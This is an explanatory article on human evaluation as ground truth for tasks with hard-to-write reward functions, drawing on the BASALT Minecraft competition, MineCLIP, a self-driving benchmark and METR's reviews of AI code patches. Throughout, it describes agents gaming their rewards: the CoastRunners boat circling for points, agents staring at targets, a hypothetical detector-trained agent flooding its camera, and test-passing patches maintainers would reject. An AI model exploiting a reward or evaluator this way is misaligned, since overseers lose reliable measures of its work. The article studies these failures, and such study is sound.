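# Human evaluation as ground truth for tasks whose reward function is too hard to write

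## What makes a reward function hard to write?

Human evaluation means measuring how well an AI system did a task by having people judge the result. Researchers use it for tasks that people can describe in a sentence and recognise when they see them done, but that nobody knows how to define in code, such as building a house in the style of the surrounding village. For these tasks, human judgment often serves as ground truth, the standard against which researchers check every other measure. Human judges cost money and make mistakes, so the practice needs a justification. The usual one starts from the reward function, a component of how engineers train AI systems to act.

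### Training on a number

In reinforcement learning, a program known as an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation and picks an action, and the reward function, itself a program, gives that behaviour a number. *FlashRFCL* (2026), a paper on training agents in simulation, sets out the standard formulation. The agent follows a policy π, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and training searches for the policy that maximises

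$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training raises the total reward the agent can expect to collect.

The formula contains nothing else, not even the name of the task or the designer's reasons for setting it. Training treats two behaviours that earn the same total as equally good, however different they look to a person. According to Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, the root problem is that training treats the reward function as "the single source of truth" about the best behaviour in every possible situation, when it is really evidence, perhaps flawed, about what the designers want.

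The standard illustration is the video game CoastRunners, a boat race that most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) recounts how OpenAI's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

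The training succeeded in that the agent scored higher than it could have by completing the course in the normal way. But the score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and it can rise without giving them what they want. OpenAI concluded that designers often find it difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what they want, so they fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

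CoastRunners is a weaker example of a hard-to-write reward function than its fame suggests. A program can easily detect when a boat crosses the finishing line, and a reward for crossing it early would at least have been aimed at the right goal. The researchers used the game's score because it was convenient. Finding out whether some goals can only be rewarded through proxies requires tasks where a program can't easily detect success.

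### Four tasks in Minecraft

BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, began in 2021 as a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Its tasks are set in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and craft in a world made of blocks. Shah, Wang and colleagues explain in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the organisers built the tasks on concepts that a program cannot easily identify, because designers outside games often face the same problem. Each task has a short English description instead of a reward function, and people who have read the description judge the results.

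*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reprints the instructions that contestants received in 2022. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), which presents a collection of recordings and judgements from the competition, reports how long human players took.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Average human attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Starting on a plain, find a cave and stop inside it, without digging down from the surface | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
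| MakeWaterfall | In the mountains, use a bucket of water to make a beautiful waterfall, then move to a spot with a scenic view of it and stop; the final view counts as a photograph | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Next to a village house, build a pen with a gate that holds at least two animals of one kind, without harming the village | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a new house in the style of the village and in an appropriate place, without harming the village, then turn round slowly to show the walls and roof | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

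Even FindCave, which looks like the easiest of these tasks to turn into code, has a reward function that is hard to write. The reward would be 1 if the agent is inside a cave and 0 otherwise, but the agent sees only the picture on the screen, so the program must decide from the pixels whether they show a cave, and nobody has a short rule for that. Two winning teams trained networks on human labels instead of writing a definition of a cave. KAIROS, which won in 2021, trained an image classifier on about 82,000 pictures that people had labelled by hand as showing caves, mountains, water, animals and so on. GoUp, which won in 2022, used 10,000 labelled images for caves and holes alone. Even so, GoUp's agent would reach areas likely to have caves and then struggle to find one, and Milani and colleagues suspect the detector was the cause.

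The competition's rules create part of this difficulty, since they forbid contestants to extract further information from inside the game. Access to Minecraft's internal data would make the problem easier. Shah and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that real-world engineers usually have no perfect simulator to consult.

Internal data would help much less with MakeWaterfall, which depends on taste. A program could have the position of every block on the mountain and still have no criterion for a scenic picture. Style poses the same problem in BuildVillageHouse. The organisers told contestants that they need not copy an existing house and that slight deviations within the same style were more interesting. A program that measured similarity to the neighbouring houses would score an exact copy highest, while one that checked only the materials would accept a heap of the right blocks. The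 agent also has to choose the materials. The documentation of MineRL, the software on which the competition runs, lists thirty kinds of item in the agent's starting inventory, from acacia logs to packed ice, which suit different types of village.

A reward function also has to include conditions that people take for granted. "Don't harm the village" is clear enough to a human player. When asked to clarify, the organisers gave an incomplete list of examples: taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. If a reward function leaves out farms, the agent gets no penalty for trampling them. A blanket penalty for changing anything wouldn't work either, because the agent may have to level the ground before it builds, may break blocks that it put in the wrong place, and may kill surplus animals that wander into its pen. Milani and colleagues point out that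 designers would have to list every outcome and constraint in advance to write the function properly.

The problem extends beyond Minecraft. Shah and colleagues imagine a woman who tells her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably warn her before buying it. No designer could list in advance every situation in which an assistant should hesitate.

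### Writing a reward for MakeWaterfall

The simplest rule a designer could write gives a reward of 1 when the agent empties its bucket. The agent can earn that reward by pouring water on level ground, where it makes a puddle, and ignoring the photograph. If the rule rewards every pour, the agent can scoop the water up and pour it out again until time runs out, much as the CoastRunners boat kept circling the lagoon for points.

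If the designer instead gave a reward of 1 when the last frame shows a waterfall (assuming some program can recognise one), an agent could earn it by photographing a natural waterfall in the mountains, without emptying its bucket. The organisers' own baseline agent, which imitated recordings of human players, learned to walk up to waterfalls and typically did not create any.

Combining the two conditions closes that gap. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to compare finished agents fairly and objectively, though not as a reward. It counts an attempt at MakeWaterfall as a success if the agent places the water and has the waterfall in view in the final frame. Human players pass every time. The paper's own agent, Mirror, which learns from videos of human play and from its own practice, passes 36% of the time across eleven test worlds, as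 does GoUp's agent, which follows pre-programmed actions. The rule is a sensible test of whether an agent can do the mechanical part of the task, but it leaves out the words "beautiful" and "scenic", so a trickle seen from two blocks away scores the same as a scenic waterfall. Human judges found that GoUp's agent came fairly close to human players in how often it made a waterfall, but did badly at choosing a location and taking a good picture.

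So the designer adds a term for beauty, perhaps the height of the fall multiplied by the share of the picture it fills. The best policy is now to find the highest cliff and stand with the camera pressed against the water. The designer can fix this by requiring a minimum distance, and then fix the problems that rule creates. Each version will be a better proxy than the last, but none will include what the judges look for.

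### Easy to write, hard to learn from

Agents also fail at tasks whose reward takes one line to write. A program can check whether a player has obtained a diamond in Minecraft by looking in the inventory, and the result leaves no room for reasonable dispute. But a player starting with nothing must chop wood, craft tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground to get one, which can take up to an hour. Ryu and colleagues report that a version of their agent trained on recordings of human players' actions found a diamond in 5.5% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for Dreamer 4, the best earlier agent of its type.

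A reward can come too rarely for an agent to learn from it. *AlphaCNOT* (2026), a paper on simplifying quantum circuits, describes this problem for a reward that is 1 when the circuit is solved and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent has no chance of solving the first circuits it meets, so it receives 0 whatever it does and can't learn which actions are better. Discounting can also shrink a distant reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and Minecraft's twenty steps a second, a reward of 1 fifty seconds ahead is worth about 0.00004 now.

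The common remedy is to reward progress toward the goal. In MineRL's diamond task, as *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) describes it, the agent earns reward at milestones such as logs, planks, pickaxes and iron. *ARM-FM* (2025) used automatically generated intermediate rewards in a similar block world whose own reward came only from the diamond, and its agent consistently learned the full sequence of steps.

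Intermediate rewards are proxies too, and they can go wrong. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as helper rewards along the track that changed the best strategy from racing to circling. Helper rewards are safe if they are "potential-based", which means the agent gains reward when it moves closer to the goal and loses the same amount when it moves away, so circling gives no net reward. In the diamond task, a designer who gets the helper rewards wrong will find out, because the inventory shows whether the agent ever got a diamond. *AlphaCNOT* used this kind of direct check in training. It trained first on a measure of distance from the solution, then added a phase on the plain 1-or-0 reward, and the combination did better than the distance measure alone. MakeWaterfall has no plain reward, so a designer can't do the same there.

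### Learning from people, and how to test it

Learning from human feedback means training an AI system on people's demonstrations, comparisons or corrections instead of on a hand-written reward function. Someone who cannot define a scenic view can still record herself setting one up, or say which of two pictures is better. Shah and colleagues give the example of summarising articles, where the quality of a summary depends on which details matter in context. No formula captures that, yet researchers got strong results by training a system to imitate human summaries and then to learn from people's comparisons between summaries. This feedback is used in training, whereas human evaluation measures the result afterwards, even if the same people do both.

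Before BASALT, researchers typically tested these methods on games and simulations that already had a score. They trained the agent on feedback, then used its score as the ground truth for its performance. This is easy and exact, but Shah and colleagues object that in such games the surroundings may already reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that fails to do what winning requires gets stuck or dies. As a result, agents trained only to seek out novelty tend to score well, even though they never receive the score as a reward. In a test with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, experimenters disabled the part of an imitation method that compares the agent with an expert, so that every step earned the same reward, log 2. The agent still reached a score of 1,000, about a third of the expert's, because staying upright for longer goes with a higher score.

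A high score in such a test is therefore poor evidence that the agent learned anything from people. This doesn't invalidate every earlier result, because a method that far outscores a curiosity-driven agent on the same game presumably learned something from the feedback. But researchers have to make that comparison, and a test in which an agent loses so little by ignoring people is a bad place to study learning from them.

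Minecraft gives far fewer hints about what to reward. An agent that starts in a village can build a house, pen in two cows or wander off, and the game continues whichever it does. The organisers chose Minecraft for this openness, but it also means there is no final score for them to look up.

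## Why can such a task not be scored automatically?

The BASALT organisers did not write their own score because they believed nobody could write one for these tasks. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, wrote in his *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021 that it is challenging to write a reward function for the tasks. Programs therefore can't evaluate the agents either, he argued, since "otherwise that could be turned into a reward function". He took this to suggest that human evaluation should be the ground truth. In the more guarded competition proposal, Shah and colleagues call human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" because any other metric "would probably require some sort of formal specification".

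### The argument step by step

Shah's version fits into a sentence and leaves some of its steps unstated. With those filled in, it runs as follows.

1. If a program scored every possible attempt at a task as people would, that program could serve as the task's reward function.
2. Nobody has a reward function for the task.
3. So nobody has a program that scores every possible attempt as people would.
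4. People can recognise a successful attempt, even though they cannot define success.
5. So human judgement should be the ground truth for the task.

The inference from the missing reward function to the missing score is valid. Turning a score into a reward takes almost no work:

$$r_t = 0 \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = S(\tau)$$

Here τ is the whole attempt, T is its last step and S(τ) is the score. If later rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), the agent's total reward equals its score, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected score. The agent might learn slowly because the reward arrives only at the end, but it would be trained on the right objective.

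In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to build an environment for reinforcement learning. From this he concludes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls the "verifier's law".

Shah moves from "challenging" in the premise to "can't" in the conclusion, but the reasoning supports only the claim that writing a complete score is at least as hard as writing the reward function, because the score could be used as a reward function. If the reward function is very hard but not impossible to write, the same is true of the score.

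The organisers let contestants test the premise that the reward function is too hard to write. Contestants could use any method, including trying to write a reward function by hand, as long as they took no extra data from inside the game. None of the three winning teams of 2021 relied on a hand-written reward. This result supports the premise only mildly, because the contest lasted a few months and only about five teams did more than adapt the organisers' baseline.

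A task that no program can score might be one that people can't score either, so the argument also needs the claim that people recognise success they cannot define. The Generative Design in Minecraft competition (GDMC), which is older than BASALT, relies on the same ability. Every year since 2018, entrants have submitted programs that generate a settlement on a map the entrants have not seen. According to *Impressions of the GDMC AI Settlement Generation Challenge in Minecraft* (Salge, Aranha and colleagues, 2021), no computable function determines a settlement's quality. Human judges score each settlement in four categories, and the aesthetics category mostly covers simple design errors that are obvious to a person but not to an algorithm.

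Spotting errors is easier than recognising success. Salge and colleagues admit that it is unclear what the ideal settlement would be. It might resemble what ordinary players build, which is often chaotic, or the work of professional builders. A judge can still see that a house has no door, but she can't recognise success when nobody has settled what it is.

In BASALT, the claim that human evaluation is ground truth holds almost by definition, because an agent succeeds to the extent that the judges prefer it. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues tell contestants to optimise for how the raters will judge their agents, regardless of what the organisers might care about. Outside a contest, they add, someone would also have to make sure that the raters' judgements track real-world value. The claim therefore needs much more support in a hospital or a bank than in a Minecraft competition.

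### Scoring some of the parts

A reader of Shah's newsletter replied that some automatic evaluation would be reasonable if one broke the tasks into smaller ones. For example, a program could check whether the agent had found water, even if it could not assess the beauty of the finished waterfall. Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft, but answered that the organisers wanted tasks where evaluation could not be automated, because an automatic evaluation immediately provides an automatic reward.

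That reply defends the claim about whole tasks but concedes that parts of them can be scored automatically, which is useful in practice. The rule that Ryu and colleagues used for MakeWaterfall checks one such part by requiring the agent to place water and end with a waterfall in view. The task calls for a beautiful waterfall, so a program can reject any attempt without a waterfall before anyone spends five minutes watching it. People then need to judge only the attempts that pass.

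Scoring part of the task automatically saves less work as agents get better. The waterfall rule already doesn't distinguish good human players from mediocre ones. Once every agent passes it, the agents differ only in what the program doesn't score.

A designer can't capture the whole by adding more parts either, unless she knows that her list is complete and how much each part should count. The commenter illustrated why she won't know this by asking whether a waterfall is more beautiful if there is a cave behind it. Few designers would think to include that in a scoring program, but a judge who sees such a waterfall can form an opinion immediately.

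The KAIROS team built its agent around parts of this kind. In FindCave, a script ended the attempt whenever the team's image classifier indicated with high confidence that the agent was in a cave. Shah and colleagues' retrospective reports that human judges gave the KAIROS cave-finder −0.23, against −0.26 for the organisers' simple imitation baseline, on a scale where the average entry scores 0. The agent's navigation may be more at fault than its classifier, but either way, having a cave detector did not come close to solving the task.

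### When the scorer knows more than the agent

A program that scores an attempt may have information that the agent lacks. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes 1,581 Minecraft tasks scored this way, such as surviving for a set number of days or crafting a gold pickaxe. For each task, a function takes the true state of the game world and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Another 1,560 tasks lack a straightforward success criterion and form a separate "creative" category.

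BASALT could have used the same trick. Contestants had no access to the game's internal data, so the organisers could have used it to compute a private score that no contestant could train on. Shah conceded in the same exchange that the organisers had considered tasks with automatic evaluation from internal state, but "we didn't think of tasks we liked as much". That is a preference among tasks and doesn't show that no such score can exist. His argument therefore holds only if the scorer knows no more than the people doing the training, a condition he leaves unstated. If the scorer knows more, an automatic score can exist without giving anyone a reward function.

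This does limited damage to the argument, because only a rule prevents contestants from training on such a score. The BASALT proposal had to forbid them from using internal data even if the finished agent would see only pixels. It gives the example of a contestant who reads from the game whether the agent is in a village and rewards the agent for being there. Without the rule, anyone with the data could use the score as a reward.

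Researchers also tend to use a score during development even when it is hidden from the agent. Shah's newsletter points out that researchers who test learning from human feedback on ordinary games tune their methods' settings on the true reward, and so may overestimate how well the methods work. A hidden score for BASALT would have tempted researchers to do the same.

Sometimes a game's internal data doesn't help much. Fan and colleagues classed "find an ocean" as a creative task, although everyone knows what an ocean is, because the game doesn't record where the oceans are in a randomly generated world. A program could in principle find them by searching the world block by block, but the researchers judged that this would take too much computation.

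Reference answers are another kind of extra knowledge. Wei observes that a competition maths problem becomes trivial to check once you have the answer key, and that a good set of tests does the same for many programming problems. Preparing the key or the tests is hard, but someone only has to do it once, beforehand. These cases support the link between scoring and rewarding, since developers train models on maths problems by comparing the model's answer with the known one.

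For a fuzzy task, the answer key contains only one of very many good answers. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation ran into this problem early on. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how they used metrics that count the words a text shares with a human-written reference as rewards. Models learned to produce text that raised the count but was not fluent. Later metrics, which compare meaning instead of words, made this much less common. Gehrmann also reports that metrics with access to a reference still outperform those without one, so a reference helps, but it does not make a fuzzy task as easy to check as a maths problem.

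### A score for measuring and a score for training

The word-counting metrics were built to compare systems, and the trouble Gehrmann describes came when researchers trained on them. A score used for measuring only has to be right about the outputs it is applied to, but a reward also has to be right about outputs nobody has seen yet, because training will find the ones that score highly.

Suppose someone builds a waterfall detector and tests it on 100 ordinary videos of agents attempting MakeWaterfall. People accept 50 of the videos. The detector accepts 46 of those and wrongly accepts 6 of the other 50, so it matches people's judgments on 90 videos. It makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rate when it scores two ordinary agents, A and B. Someone then trains a third agent, C, with the detector's output as its reward. Agent C learns to pour water over itself and press the camera against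 the flow until water fills the screen.

| Agent (100 new videos each) | Accepted by people | Accepted by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 60 | 60 |
| B, ordinary | 30 | 36 |
| C, trained on the detector | 0 | 100 |

The detector ranks A and B correctly and gets both numbers nearly right, but the same code is useless for measuring C.

The original check could hardly have revealed this. Suppose that ordinary agents fill the screen with water in one attempt out of 1,000. Then the chance that 100 videos contain no such attempt is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. Training takes that rare behaviour and makes it the only behaviour. In general, if a score is wrong on a fraction ε of ordinary outputs, and optimisation makes no output more than w times as common as before, then the fraction of errors afterwards is at most

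$$w \times \varepsilon$$

With the detector's ε of 0.1, a w of 10 is enough to bring this limit to 1, and the original check then guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, since an agent might also shift towards attempts that the detector judges correctly if making real waterfalls were the easiest way to get a high score.

Fan and colleagues ran into this problem with MineCLIP, a model they trained on 640,000 short YouTube clips of Minecraft, each paired with the narrator's words, to estimate the probability that a clip matches a description. To test it, they had people collect 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each of four creative tasks, including finding a nether portal (a doorway to another part of the game) and laying carpet. The model's classifications matched the human labels with F1 scores between 97 and 100, where 100 is perfect and both missed successes and false alarms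 lower the score. But when they used the raw probability as a reward for tasks with static objects, the agent could learn to stare at the object without moving closer.

Their remedy was to reward the change in probability:

$$r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

Without discounting, these rewards add up over an attempt to the final probability minus the initial one. An agent that stands still and keeps looking at the same scene earns nothing more, for the same reason that an agent gains nothing by circling when helper rewards are potential-based. The near-perfect F1 scores had not shown that this repair would be necessary.

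A score can also fail before any agent has learned to exploit it. Early in training, Fan and colleagues' agents jerked the camera about. The resulting videos looked so unlike the smooth human play MineCLIP had learned from that the quality of its reward dropped significantly, and the researchers had to penalize abrupt changes of action.

For the four creative tasks, MineCLIP both supplied the agent's reward and judged its success, including the reported 97.6% success rate at laying carpet. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against this practice for systems trained on human feedback and recommends checks that were not used in training, such as fresh human preferences. The 97.6% is therefore much weaker evidence than the agreement with human labels, even though the two numbers are similar.

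NotYourRL, the BASALT team that came third in 2021, had a similar disappointment. It trained a model to predict which of two clips was better. The model was right more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training an agent on its output brought no visible improvement. The team had run out of time to collect human judgements, so it labelled the clips with a program that preferred human play to the agent's, the agent's play to random actions, and later clips to earlier ones. A model can predict such labels by recognising how people move the camera, without learning anything about waterfalls. Shah and colleagues expected that real human feedback would have worked better. The case shows that accuracy on clips is a poor guide to usefulness as a reward, but not how well a model of real human preferences would have worked.

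Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a self-driving benchmark in *When the Score Becomes the Target*. The benchmark's score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, but gives no weight to driving in the right direction. They constructed 42 pairs of routes that matched on everything the score counts, with one car in each pair on the wrong side of the road. The wrong-way cars travelled 8.8 metres against the traffic on average, and the mean difference in score was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

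After reinforcement learning on the benchmark score, the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both, from 0.738 to 0.846 in score and from 0.946 to 0.963 in compliance. Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD started lower and had more room to improve. Plausibly, a weak planner can raise its score simply by driving better, and the score's omissions matter more once the easy gains are gone. Optimising a flawed score therefore risks making driving worse, but doesn't always do so.

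This risk can also arise outside training. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in a system that kept its trained network fixed and only searched for the route with the highest predicted score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) lists three ways language-model systems come to exploit an evaluator's mistakes: updating the model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompts. A researcher who tries fifty versions of an agent and publishes the one with the best score is also selecting, even if no agent ever received the score as a reward.

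An automatic evaluation might therefore be good even if it would make a bad reward function, which weakens Shah's argument. He is right that any automatic evaluation "could be turned into a reward function", but the lack of a good reward function doesn't show that every automatic evaluation must be bad. Gehrmann similarly argues that metrics and reward models do the same job and that researchers should build them by the same methods, but that neither can replace the other, because a model that matches human preferences in general will diverge from them on rarely seen inputs.

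Shah could reasonably reply that a benchmark exists so that researchers will try to do well on it, so they will optimise for a published score whatever its designers intended. The driving benchmark began as a measure, and developers now use its score as a reward. The GDMC organisers chose human judges partly because of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Salge and colleagues feared that entrants would otherwise write generators that scored well on a formula but produced settlements no human liked. A benchmark score has to remain a good measure even when people optimise for it, which makes it more like a reward than a private measurement.

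### Training on human verdicts

If any good score can become a reward, human judges' verdicts should be able to as well, since a developer can train on them. BASALT let contestants have people give live feedback while an agent was training. The organisers offered up to ten hours of such feedback across the four tasks when they retrained the leading entries, but none of the top teams used any.

Rewards and human comparisons can even stand in for each other. For contestants who wanted to try out their code without hiring anyone, the proposal by Shah and colleagues suggests simulating a judge on a simpler Minecraft task that has a reward R:

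$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

This is the probability that the simulated judge prefers attempt τ₁ to attempt τ₂. The number β sets how reliable the judge is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at β = 1 the judge prefers an attempt worth one point more 73% of the time. Someone with enough real comparisons can use the formula to estimate the R that best explains them. So human judgement isn't a different kind of thing from a reward function, though the original argument may seem to imply that it is.

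Human evaluation differs from an automatic score partly because it is slower and more expensive. Wei's conditions for easy training include being able to check a solution within seconds and to check many at once. A judge who watched full five-minute MakeWaterfall attempts would get through 120 of them in ten hours, and an agent learning by trial and error from scratch usually needs far more attempts than that. Without a reward function to give quick feedback, contestants also found it hard to tell whether a change had improved their agent.

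More money would narrow this gap, so it isn't a difference of principle, but the gap does make human judges harder to exploit. An agent that receives 120 verdicts has little chance to search for its judges' weaknesses, while an agent trained on a detector can probe it millions of times. Human judgement holds up as a measure partly because hardly anyone can afford to optimise against it. A developer who trains a cheap model to predict human verdicts, and then trains an agent on the predictions, gives up that protection.

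The other difference is that people notice things nobody told them to look for, while a program checks only what its author thought of. A judge who reads "make a beautiful waterfall" and sees a screen full of water will reject the video, even if nobody warned her about that trick. Shah similarly says that human evaluation should not reward the Hopper robot for merely staying upright.

GDMC judges wrote comments as well as giving scores, and Salge and colleagues report that these comments revealed elements of the evaluation that the organisers had not considered. Judges complained, for example, about water without bridges and settlements without light, and later entrants fixed some of these problems. In 2019 one entrant introduced striking high-rise buildings, which then appeared in other entrants' settlements so often that some judges complained about the repetition. A formula that rewarded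 those high-rises in 2019 would have kept rewarding them even after judges began to complain.

A judge can only notice what she can see, and a video shows only one camera's view. Gehrmann cites a finding that reinforcement learning may produce errors that are increasingly hard for people to detect. Training heavily on human approval could therefore break human judgement much as agent C broke the detector, even if it takes longer.

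### Rules nobody wrote

It is very plausible that nobody can write down the rule for a scenic view, but it doesn't follow that no program can compute it. The premise that nobody has a reward function conflates these two claims. A neural network trained on people's verdicts is a program whose rules nobody wrote. Its makers need examples of good and bad attempts, but not the formal specification that, according to the BASALT proposal, any other metric would probably require.

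The organisers almost certainly knew that a learned model might do the scoring, since they set up BASALT to encourage learning from human feedback, and one branch of that field builds such models. A contestant who had fully learned what people want from MakeWaterfall would have produced the missing reward function, and with it an automatic score. The premise that nobody has such a function therefore describes the situation in 2021, and the progress BASALT was meant to promote could make it false. Only experiments can show whether learned models judge well enough, and those experiments have to include attempts by agents that trained against the model.

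### Which claim survives

Strictly speaking, the argument shows only that anyone without a perfect reward function also lacks a perfect automatic score. This is true almost by definition, because a program that scored every possible attempt as people would is a perfect reward function. The argument gives no reason to pay human judges when an imperfect score would do, and every automatic score in use is imperfect.

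The staring agents and the wrong-way cars both support a weaker claim, that for fuzzy tasks a score that is safe to optimise is harder to get than one that is fit for measuring. This generalisation has exceptions. For example, an architect could draw a plan of one particular village with a good new house in it, and a program with access to the game's data could give a reward of 1 for matching the plan block by block and 0 otherwise. That reward is safe to optimise, since only a good result earns it. It is nearly useless as a measure, because it gives 0 to every other good house as well as to every heap of dirt. It also moves the human judgement to the start of the process, where someone has to approve a plan for each village.

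On the weaker claim, a researcher can reasonably use an automatic score to compare agents that nobody has trained, tuned or selected on it, provided someone has checked the score against human judgments of similar attempts. Once somebody has optimised the score, that check no longer covers the new attempts, and the researcher needs evidence of quality that is, in Wahi's words, "independent of the score being optimized". For a task like MakeWaterfall, the obvious way to get this evidence is to have people judge the new attempts. How many they need to watch depends on the failure. One video is enough to expose agent C, but a judge would have to watch a great many drives to notice that ReCogDrive's compliance had slipped from 0.980 to 0.967.

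## Do automatic scores and people disagree about the same work?

A researcher can check an automatic score by having people judge work that a program has already scored. Software is the best case for this because tests cover only part of what programmers want from new code. A program can check whether the code runs and returns the right answers, but the people who will maintain it have to judge whether it is clear, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

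In an open-source project, users report faults and ask for features in public notes called issues. A contributor answers an issue with a patch, a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers then either merge the patch into the official version or send it back. Contributors often submit tests with their patches, and benchmark designers reuse those tests to score AI agents. The designers give an agent the same issue and count its patch as correct if it passes the tests that came with the contributor's patch.

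One issue in stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, is a request for a function that extracts part of a text and treats every emoji as a single character. The human contributor wrote 26 tests for it. One requires the function to return "hel" as the first three characters of "hello". Another gives it a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand emoji, and requires it to return the pizza. An agent could pass tests like these with code that no other programmer could follow.

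### Working code that nobody would merge

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 uses that issue and 17 others. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, took 15 of the issues from stdlib-js and three from another large project, hypothesis. Human maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. METR gave them to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without showing it the tests. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, each for a different issue, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

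The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure, and one patch could have several.

| Failure | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The core function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The agent's own tests leave out major parts | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
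| Other problems of quality, such as long-winded or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Three of the four patches that passed the tests had a working core, but the reviewers found a fault in the core of the fourth. On the other kinds of problem, the four did little better than the patches that failed the tests. All 15 patches had at least three of the five kinds of problem.

A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't show how close a patch came to being mergeable. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 patches mergeable, and 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests, which is about a third of the time the original maintainers took for the whole task. An unmergeable patch may therefore still be useful. METR calls these estimates very rough because its own staff made them by comparing each patch with the human solution.

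The verdict also depends on the project's standards. Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors, and METR notes that much software has looser standards. A missing page of documentation that rules out a patch to stdlib-js might not matter in a script that one person will use for a week.

The study had only four patches that passed the tests, too few to estimate reliably how often such patches are fit to merge. Even if half of all test-passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time.

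### Asking the maintainers

METR published a larger study in March 2026, this time with maintainers as the judges. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR included the other 31 to see whether good patches were failing the tests.

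The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. METR asked them to judge as they would in real life, except that they should overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also measured how they treated good human work. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections presumably turned on finishing touches. A model whose patches got the same treatment as merged human work would therefore score 68%, and METR uses that figure as the new 100%:

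$$\text{corrected merge rate} = \frac{\text{share of issues with an accepted patch}}{0.68}$$

If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its corrected rate is 50%. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

After this correction, the merge rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency. The result hardly changes if a patch counts as a success whenever the maintainer considers it at least 80% finished, a standard that about 85% of the human patches meet.

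The correction rests on assumptions that could push the answer either way. Let q be the share of patches that really are fit to merge, a the chance that a maintainer accepts a fit patch, and b the chance that she accepts an unfit one. The share she accepts is then

$$m = aq + b(1-q)$$

METR's correction assumes that maintainers accept 68% of fit patches (a = 0.68) and no unfit ones (b = 0). If they also accept one unfit patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the patches are fit, so the corrected figure of 50% is too high. But METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. In that case 68% is too high, which makes the corrected figure too low.

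The 68% is also an estimate from only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include its uncertainty. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. Dividing by those two figures would give the model that scored 34% an adjusted score between 42% and 62%.

None of this comes close to removing the gap. The five models passed the tests on 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, and the uncorrected gap of 34.9 points implies that maintainers would merge about 21%. For strictness alone to explain the difference, maintainers would have to reject more than 60% of good patches, but they rejected only 32% of the human-written ones.

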